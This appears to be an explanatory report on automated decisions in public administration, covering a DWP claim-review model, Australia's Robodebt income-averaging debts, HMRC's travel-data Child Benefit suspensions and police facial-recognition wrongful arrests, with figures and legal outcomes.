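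A smaller effect would also support targeting checks in this way. The department argues that it cannot ignore fraud and that checking everyone would delay payments to people who need them. A model that finds fraud more often than chance also means that fewer honest people are checked for each fraud found. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, officials checking at random would have to examine 5,000 to find 100 frauds, and 4,900 of those checks would be on honest claimants. With a model 2.9 times as good, they would need about 1,720 checks, some 1,620 of them on honest claimants. This argument is good if the agency uses the model to make fewer checks, but weaker if it makes as many as before or more. Under any such model, the remaining checks fall mostly on people who resemble past suspects.

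### Choosing claims for review

The department is now testing a second model on live claims. It described the test to the Public Accounts Committee in November 2026. The model helps select existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which officials check whether a payment is still correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department says staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers warn the model could disadvantage some claimants.

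The government presents these reviews as a way to protect people as well as public money, because catching an error early leaves a claimant with a smaller debt. In a press release, DWP credits its efforts with blocking £1 billion in incorrect payments and stresses that the reviews are not fraud investigations. That distinction may mean little to the person under review. In December 2026 a disabled woman said the department had "destroyed" her life by repeatedly reviewing her claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts, according to Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026). There is no evidence that the new model selected her, but her account is a reason to count the burden of a review as a harm even when payments continue, whereas the fairness assessment of the advances model measured only delay.

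The department has resisted giving outsiders much detail. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that officials told MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters. That concern is reasonable for the list of risk factors, but much less so for error rates. The campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* says that the department went to court to keep details of the advances model's data risks secret, and that the department's internal analyses found disparities in several pilot tools as well.

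In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It could still be using one to send requests to an official for review. The reply listed the department's savings targets but gave none of the figures Spencer had asked for.

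## Benefits stopped or reclaimed by data matching: Robodebt and British Child Benefit

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, and Britain's recent checks on Child Benefit each relied on a data match and a simple fixed rule, not machine learning. These rules were applied to tens or hundreds of thousands of people and did much the same damage as the self-learning model in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Officials treated a mismatch between two databases as evidence against a person, took or withheld money, and left that person to prove them wrong.

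### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Claimants declared these earnings to Centrelink, the welfare office of the Department of Human Services (DHS). The tax office recorded the total each employer had paid them, often for a whole financial year. Between 2015 and 2019, DHS compared the two records. If they differed and the person did not explain why, its software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit.

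Suppose, using invented figures, that a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops working and claims benefit for the other 13. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400. She correctly received A$600, but someone earning A$1,000 would be due only A$300. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$300 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, producing a false debt of A$3,900.

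Averaging would also miscalculate a dishonest claimant's debt. A student who declared nothing and claimed the full benefit during the 13 fortnights when she was working would owe A$7,800, because wages of A$2,000 would have cut her benefit to zero. The software would charge her A$3,900, the same as the honest student, because an annual total does not show when someone worked. Exact dates from the employer would have distinguished the two students, but employers did not have to report anything more precise than the financial year.

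Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview by Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry. She explains that DHS had matched tax records for years, but had used a discrepancy only as a reason to look into a case. Its staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a large overpayment. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and from September 2016 DHS sent 20,000 notices a week.

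### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, required the employer to give details. Under the new scheme, DHS sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain the discrepancy. Anyone who did not explain it could be given a debt and a 10% penalty, although DHS had not established that they had failed to report anything.

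Many people had no realistic way to answer. The debts went back about five years, but the department's website had told claimants to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. DHS wrote to former claimants at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. DHS deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online.

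People who answered could also end up with a debt. The website showed them the employer's total to confirm, but did not warn those who truthfully confirmed it that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The department deducted debts from current benefits, seized tax refunds and sent in debt collectors. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) describes Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother who had agreed to a payment plan. In 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, and she could not afford medical care for her sick daughter. The press reported a young man's suicide within months of the full launch, and later accounts link the scheme to several other suicides.

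### Five years of legal warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised the department that averaging might conflict with the law. In February 2015 a briefing to ministers said that the scheme would need new legislation. Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had been paid. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, approved further work on the scheme, including the legal change. But the proposal that reached Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

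Several officials objected, and The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* traces some of their warnings. In January 2015 an official named Kimber drafted an email saying that neither policy nor legislation supported the change, but the final wording was milder. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, raised concerns about averaging the same month. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. According to The Canberra Times, she warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and retired in 2017 after nobody acted. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that in 2017 the DHS lawyer Mark Gladman told a colleague the legal argument for the scheme was "weak".

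By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. DHS paused the online system, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined whether it was lawful. DSS officials first gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 opinion but falsely told him that DHS had since changed the process to address the objections in it. He concluded in April that the system followed the law. DHS resumed the scheme, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

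Claimants could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS did not appeal these rulings. It recalculated the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other claimants could not learn from them. In August 2018 a law firm sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and officials never asked for a final version.

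Two claimants then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling, but it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice. He advised in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, with a court declaration to the same effect, and announced on 19 November that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

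### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. It reversed every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, including those of people who may have owed a smaller amount, so these figures do not show how many people owed nothing. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

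People who had paid false debts also claimed compensation. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the first settlement, approved in June 2021, which covered interest and legal costs. The Royal Commission later found evidence that officials had known of the legal problem. The claimants' lawyers returned to court, and Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the first settlement and approved a larger one. The judgment's headings include "fiasco in public administration" and misfeasance in public office, the civil wrong of knowingly or recklessly abusing official power. Because the parties settled, that claim did not go to a full trial.

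Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at A$475 million. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which would give them an average of A$3,800 each. That is about a third of the number who had received refunds, though the two groups may not match exactly. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned group members that they would get nothing unless they registered by 6 March 2026. DHS had similarly raised debts against people who did not reply to a letter.

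### Sanctions and law reform

Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter, which the government released in March 2026. She had referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. Wilson, who had questioned averaging in 2015, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

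The anti-corruption investigators cleared Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino and Morrison of corruption. Holmes had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, but the investigators blamed his departments for failing to make him see that their advice was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result as clearing his name.

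Nobody will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation. Findings of corruption require proof on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than criminal courts require. Key admissions that witnesses made to the investigators are also inadmissible in a criminal trial.

Workplace discipline reached more people but had little effect on most of them. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) found that 12 current and former officials had together broken the public service code 97 times. Only the four still in the service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. Former agency heads disputed whether the service could investigate them, and Parliament amended the law in August 2024 to confirm that it could.

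The anti-corruption investigators say the government has carried out the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and on how agencies deal with the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules, a clear route to review and a body able to audit the systems. The independent MP Chaney (2026) was still calling for stronger regulation in March 2026, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*. *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* (2026), from the opposition Australian Greens, cites an Ombudsman's finding that the two agencies had broken social security law for six years. The finding suggests that the reforms had not fixed the wider system.

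### British travel records read as emigration

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million British families. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax department that pays it, may hear nothing from a family between a baby's birth and the child's sixteenth birthday. Parents who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but many don't tell HMRC. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office to match claimants against airline records and identify those who appeared to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

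The match treated a recorded departure without a recorded return as a sign of emigration. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why this was weak evidence. The records come mainly from details that airlines send before departure, so they include people who never boarded. Border-control data on people leaving might have corrected these errors, but Britain does not collect it. The match also covered only flights, so a family who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared to be still abroad.

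In Northern Ireland the problem was worse, because people can fly home to Dublin and drive across an open border. HMRC investigated 826 claimants there, and 744 of them (90%) turned out to be eligible. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* (2026) describes families who had not travelled. One had booked a trip to a wedding in Norway that was then cancelled. Another never left for Italy because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

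HMRC knew that the records could not prove where someone lived, and in a 2024 pilot its staff checked them against payroll data. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and 4,183 matches remained after a few simple exclusions. HMRC eventually judged 2,245 of them ineligible and 1,938 eligible. The match had wrongly flagged only about 1% of the eligible people in the sample, but because few claimants had emigrated, just 54% of the people it flagged were ineligible.

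### The missing payroll check

During the pilot, experienced staff looked for signs that flagged people were still working in Britain. They removed 527 people from the flagged group before HMRC contacted them or stopped their payments. The check was imperfect because payroll records leave out the self-employed, but it used data HMRC already had and required nothing from the family.

HMRC planned to use experienced staff for the full launch too. When they were not available in time, it brought in temporary workers and decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them. Staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to move the check to the end of the process, after the suspension of payments. No senior official was responsible for the project as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk. HMRC did not tell the cross-government board that had overseen the pilot.

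The Home Office also looked for absences over the previous five years, instead of the previous 12 months as in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the launch. Some flags were for absences that had ended before the child was born.

Between August and October 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended each family's payments at once. It told auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each suspension. But without the payroll check, that person had little evidence other than the match. At the busiest point staff opened 5,240 enquiries in a week.

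Families then had to prove that they lived in Britain. HMRC believes most of them received the form for people travelling to Europe, which had 73 questions over 14 pages. The form used in the pilot had 14 questions. The requested evidence included return tickets, which families that had cancelled their trips could not provide. In its assessment before the launch, HMRC had predicted a small administrative burden for eligible families.

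### How many families lost payments wrongly

HMRC suspended Child Benefit for roughly 23,000 families, a total that Morning Star reports as the number who wrongly lost it. By April 2026 HMRC had found 14,156 of the families eligible (59%) and 9,010 ineligible (38%), with the rest undecided. The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives a figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants. That figure appears to leave out 5,327 people whom HMRC cleared when it finally ran the payroll check.

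The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gives an earlier figure of more than 17,000, close to the 71% that HMRC once reported to MPs. Early counts of eligible families were too high because these families answered quickly, while HMRC waited before ruling against those who did not reply. The share of closed cases found ineligible rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later.

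The latest count, in a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026), is about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible families as of late July. The ineligible total had fallen by about 300 since March as people asked HMRC to reconsider. It may still include some eligible families, because HMRC ended payments to those who never responded, and they may not have emigrated.

Dropping the payroll check explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had run the check first and removed the same 5,327 people, it would still have suspended payments to 18,467 families. Of these, 9,010 (49%) proved ineligible, so about half would have wrongly lost payments for a time. An earlier check might have cleared a few more people, since some had already proved their eligibility in other ways. Because the evidence was so uncertain, HMRC caused much of the harm by stopping payments before asking any questions.

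### The repair

HMRC restored payments to eligible families and backdated them. It also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and let them confirm by phone that they lived in Britain. It had dealt with 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, but could not tell auditors how long the average family had waited. A family with two children went without about £45 a week while it waited.

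People who could show financial loss or distress could claim compensation. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC presents the low total and the low number of complaints as reassuring. But people had to ask for the money and document their loss, so the total is weak evidence of how much harm there was. HMRC had also handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme.

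Marks accepted all the auditors' recommendations. When the checks resumed in March 2026, HMRC restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail records, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled through Ireland. It now writes to families and gives them at least a month to respond before it stops any payment. By late July it had closed about 650 of nearly 4,100 new cases. Almost half of those families were ineligible, but the checks still flag many who are eligible.

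The auditors did not want HMRC to abandon the idea. The first launch saved an estimated £60 million, and Child Benefit loses about £270 million a year to fraud and error of all kinds. HMRC had forecast savings of £350 million over five years but now expects less. To limit the shortfall, it is considering a longer search period, with a safeguard against flagging absences that predate a family's claim.

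### Three years and six weeks

The two errors came to light at similar speeds, but the agencies took very different amounts of time to stop.

| | Robodebt | Child Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before launch | Lawyers doubted in 2014 that averaging was legal | The Home Office advised that travel data could not settle residence |
| Large-scale use began | September 2016 | Mid-September 2025 |
| Errors became widely known | December 2016 | Mid-October 2025 |
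| Agency stopped the practice | November 2019 | End of October 2025 |
| Time in large-scale use | About 38 months, with a pause in 2017 | About six weeks |

In both cases the people affected raised the alarm, and journalists and politicians took it up. HMRC's own indicators were of little help, since overall complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, although phone calls did. *Child Benefit*, a minister's answer to Parliament (Tomlinson, 2026), dates HMRC's discovery of the payroll problem to mid-October. By then The Detail and the Guardian were also reporting on wrongly flagged families. Robodebt's designers had made phone calls a weaker warning sign by leaving the phone number off their letters, although press coverage was prominent by January 2017.

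HMRC also had less to lose by admitting the mistake, because it could restore the payroll check and still find thousands of ineligible claimants. If DHS had given up averaging, it would have had to return to slow individual reviews and would have lost most of the savings it had promised. Its officials would also have had to explain why Cabinet had not heard about the legal advice. DHS stopped averaging only when the Solicitor-General told the government that the debts had no legal basis.

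## Facial recognition: wrongful arrests and scans on the street

When facial recognition software finds a face that resembles a suspect's, police sometimes treat the resemblance as an identification, much as HMRC treated a missing return flight as a sign that a family had emigrated. US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested at least 16 people after a face search. One of them, Angela Lipps of Tennessee, spent about six months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited.

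Most of these arrests began with a *one-to-many face search*, which compares one image with a database and returns the most similar faces, even if the right person is not in the database. Police in London and immigration officers in the United States also scan people's faces in the street, where a match can lead to a stop within seconds.

### How software ranks faces

An officer starts a face search with a *probe image*, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software finds the face, may resize or sharpen it, and converts it into a template, as explained in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman whom police arrested after a face search. In modern systems the template is a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train a neural network on photographs of many people until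 pictures of the same person produce more similar vectors than pictures of different people do. The individual numbers usually don't match a nameable feature, such as the width of a nose.

The software then compares the probe's vector with every vector in the database. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

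Suppose, for simplicity, that the system represents each face with two numbers. The probe is (0.6, 0.8), and the database holds Ann at (0.8, 0.6), Beth at (0, 1) and Carol at (1, 0). Ann scores 0.96, Beth 0.80 and Carol 0.60, so Ann ranks first, although none of them committed the crime. If the database also held the culprit's photograph, it might score 0.99 and move Ann to second place, but Ann would still score 0.96. An officer therefore cannot tell from Ann's score whether the culprit is in the database.

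For the same reason, a similarity of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person. Developers can set a program to return only faces above a similarity threshold. But investigators often receive a list of the closest faces, however weak the resemblance, and at most one person on it can be the culprit.

Larger databases contain more look-alikes. Florida's FACES system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs, and at least 196 police agencies could use it. If a stranger's photograph had, hypothetically, a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a certain match score, a search of that database would return about 38 such photographs.

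### Why a witness can repeat the mistake

Police often show a witness the software's candidate in a photo lineup, among five or so "fillers", people they know to be innocent. The software chose the candidate for resembling the culprit, and officers chose the fillers for resembling the candidate, so an innocent candidate will usually look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup. This makes the witness's choice weaker evidence than it appears. The ACLU (2024) made this argument to a court in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested.

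Suppose, with invented numbers, that police think there is an even chance that a suspect is guilty. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a lineup of six 70% of the time, and an innocent suspect whom police found without a face search one time in six. A pick should then raise the police's estimate to about 81%. If the suspect came from a face search instead, and witnesses pick an innocent look-alike 60% of the time, a pick should raise the estimate only to about 54%.

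Police had shown witnesses a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests the ACLU knew of in mid-2026. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a lineup.

### Accuracy in official tests

Facial recognition software is very accurate with good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2018 that the best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of millions of mugshots. In those searches, the person was in the database and both pictures were frontal and well lit. Low resolution, shadow, a turned head and a partly covered face all make a search less reliable, and security camera images often have several of these faults.

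The image in Dillon's case was particularly poor. A sergeant had used his phone to photograph a screen playing the footage, according to *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026). A detective in another city offered to help if he could get a picture that was not of a screen, but Dillon's lawyers say the investigating officer never sent one.

Facial recognition also misidentifies some groups more often than others. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. When algorithms searched a database for a match to one face, African American women had the highest rates of false positives, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

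In December 2025 the UK Home Office published National Physical Laboratory test results for the software that police used to search their national database. When the person was not in the database, the software, set to one of the lower thresholds, still returned a false candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. A higher threshold reduces the gap but also produces fewer useful leads. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias.

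Human review is a weak safeguard against these errors. The ACLU cites research in which professional face examiners made mistakes about 30% of the time on simulated searches. Their task is hard because the software has already filtered out people who look obviously different.

### Angela Lipps

Lipps's case began when a woman used a fake identity card at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, investigating a similar case, ran the photographs on fake cards through their own software, which picked out Lipps's picture from social media. They passed the lead to Fargo. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the banks' surveillance footage.

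Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later pointed out that the photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it. It is unclear whose face was on this card. If the forger had used a picture of Lipps, the software would have matched the photograph correctly and still led the police to an innocent woman.

Lipps's lawsuit alleges that her build, features and tattoos did not match those of the woman in the footage, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Detective Lucas Heck still requested a warrant. West Fargo's police, who had produced the lead, said they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

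Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025, while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She remained in a Tennessee jail until October. Her lawsuit attributes that delay to alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, whereas FindLaw attributes it to her attempt to contest extradition. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond she could not pay. Prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee. By then she had lost her home and car.

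Zibolski said the local jail had not told his department she was there, and that officers could have resolved the matter sooner if it had. Notice from the jail might have shortened the period from October to December, but it would not have prevented her arrest or the months in Tennessee. The police could have looked for evidence of her whereabouts before asking for a warrant.

Zibolski at first defended the investigation, as WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation* reported. On 24 March 2026 he admitted errors and apologised to the public, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had found no malicious conduct and that discipline might not follow. He also noted that prosecutors had reviewed the case.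 A judge had also approved the warrant, so the police, prosecutors and court could each have stopped the arrest, and each could say the others were responsible.

The next day the department issued a new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026). Officers must treat a search result only as a lead, and a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports it before the case goes to a prosecutor. Officers may no longer use another police force's software. These rules address most of what went wrong for Lipps, but the policy does not mention photo lineups. If a witness picks the person the software suggested from a lineup, a supervisor could still accept that as independent evidence.

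Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September. Her lawyer complained that nobody had formally cleared her of suspicion, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026). In December, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported that Fargo denied her allegations and had asked the court to dismiss the case permanently.

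### What the judge did not see

Dillon's lawsuit gives more detail about how officers handled a search result because his lawyers obtained internal police records, though their account is still one side's allegations. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. A patrol officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a poor photograph of the suspect through face recognition software and emailed the result as a match, with the line "Similarity: 93%".

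Three days later an analyst in the same office ran the photograph through several programs and found nothing. According to the lawsuit, nobody compared the two results or told the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, about the second. O'Connell also asked whether licence-plate cameras had recorded Dillon's truck or motorcycle in the area around the date of the crime, and they had not. The absence of a record is weak evidence of innocence, since a driver may happen not to pass a camera, but O'Connell allegedly left it out of his request for an arrest warrant.

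The photo lineup added little evidence. The girl had described a man she thought was in his sixties, but the fillers were about 44 to 54, around Dillon's age. Officers showed the lineup only to the restaurant's manager, who had not seen the incident. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later. O'Connell became a corporal soon afterwards.

The agencies have blamed one another. Jacksonville Beach police say that prosecutors decide which warrant requests go ahead. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, says that results "are never 'matches'" and that any officer who makes an arrest based on them is solely liable, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the rules. Jacksonville Beach police had a similar rule,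 but the ACLU says they gave officers no guidance on what evidence they needed before asking for a warrant.

A judge cannot question the use of face recognition if police do not disclose it. In a Cleveland murder case, police asked for a warrant to search a man's home without telling the judge that face recognition had led them to him, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*. They found evidence there, so the software may well have identified the right man. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and prosecutors appealed.

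### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026 a federal judge addressed the question directly in a lawsuit brought by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

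Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

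At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so the ruling does not establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can still contest the facts. Meredith refused him qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer may be able to raise that defence again once the evidence has been gathered. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow a district court.

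The word "uncorroborated" further limits the ruling to cases where a detective has only a search result. In most of the known wrongful arrests, a witness had also picked the suspect from a lineup, and the police would argue that this was corroboration. A court would have to accept the argument about look-alikes to reject that defence.

Before the judgment, Kentucky's police already had a written rule that a face search does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest. The rule appears in a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025). Osorio says his local force had a similar policy when Kilmer arrested him. The ruling matters mainly because an officer who ignores such a policy may now have to answer for it in court.

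### How many people police have wrongly arrested

Counts of American cases differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* found at least nine as of March 2026, while the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 in June. The ACLU's complaint for Dillon names most or all of the 15, but not Osorio or Jason Killinger, a truck driver who sued over an arrest in Reno, Nevada. Adding these two to the people it names brings the total to at least 16.

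The real number is probably higher, because cases can take years to become public. The complaint gives dates of arrest and first publicity for 12 people, and the median delay between the two was about nine months. For Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested in 2021 on behalf of Maryland police, the delay was nearly five years. She left jail with no phone or money and later lost her job, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. If the delays continue, the public has yet to hear of many wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026.

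Other wrongful arrests may never become public. The United States has no national register of face searches, and defendants have no reason to suspect one if their police file does not mention it. Some innocent people plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. The people in the known cases could often prove that they were elsewhere, but someone who lives near the crime and was home alone cannot. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* quotes an ACLU lawyer who believes that such arrests are more common than people think, especially among Black people. These reasons for undercounting support his first claim, but the known cases are too few and too unrepresentative to measure the racial difference.

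Jacksonville's sheriff also had Jalil Richardson of North Carolina jailed for nearly three months over a car theft before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), another report on a wrongful arrest in Jacksonville, puts the arrested man's financial loss at $45,000.

### What police gain from face searches

Police argue that the wrongful arrests are rare among the many crimes solved. The best-known American figures come from James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, who wrote in 2019 that his detectives had requested 7,024 face searches in 2018. Analysts returned possible matches in 1,851 cases, which led to 998 arrests. Those figures suggest that the tool produces leads when detectives have little else, and that analysts can discard most searches.

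They do not show how many of the 998 people were guilty or how many the police would have found anyway. If 1% of those arrests were wrong (a hypothetical rate), one city would have made about ten wrongful arrests in a year. The known national total could therefore reflect either a very reliable system or one whose errors rarely become public.

A good lead can still save an investigation if officers use it to look for evidence that the software has not influenced. A phone's location, a purchase or a fingerprint can show that the candidate was at the scene. Such evidence can also clear someone before an arrest, as bank records could have cleared Lipps.

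### Live scans in London

*Live facial recognition* compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. EU law restricts it to narrow purposes, but London's Metropolitan Police use it routinely, with cameras mostly on vans. The system converts each face into a vector and alerts nearby officers if the similarity to someone on the list exceeds a threshold. The officers compare the pictures and decide whether to stop the person.

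The force's annual report on the technology covers the year to September 2025.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | About 3.1 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Arrests | 962 |

On these figures, 99.5% of alerts were correct. The force prefers a more flattering figure, false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which was 0.0003%. That share is low partly because almost nobody who walks past the cameras is on the watchlist. Neither figure measures how many wanted people passed the cameras without an alert.

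The record is still much better than that of American police searches, partly because the watchlist contains thousands of people rather than tens of millions of images, so there are fewer look-alikes. The cameras also take clear pictures at close range, and the threshold for a match is high enough to reject most weak resemblances. An officer can speak to the person before making an arrest. More than half of the alerts did not lead to an arrest. Some people are on the list because a court has imposed conditions on them, and officers may only need to check that they are complying.

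Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. If half of the people scanned had been Black, eight or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time; if a third had been, less than 1% of the time. The force does not know the ethnicity of everyone who passes, and having many Black people on the watchlist would also produce more false alerts for Black passers-by. Ten alerts are too few to separate these causes, but they are a good reason to keep testing.

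Facial recognition software wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, near London Bridge station in February 2024. Officers held him for almost half an hour, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he showed them identification that contradicted the match. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force in the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026. They argued that its policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The force argued that the policy was lawful.

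### Mobile Fortify

American immigration officers can use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone in the street and search government images for the person's name, nationality and immigration record. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app's existence in June 2025, reported that the app could draw on about 200 million images.

That makes its task much harder than the one in London. If photographs of two strangers had a one-in-ten-million chance of passing the threshold (again an invented rate), scanning faces against a watchlist of 10,000 would produce about one false match per 1,000 faces, while scanning against 200 million images would produce about 20 false matches per face. The Department of Homeland Security says the app uses a high threshold and searches only limited sets of immigration data, both of which would reduce false matches. The department has not published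 an error rate for street scans.

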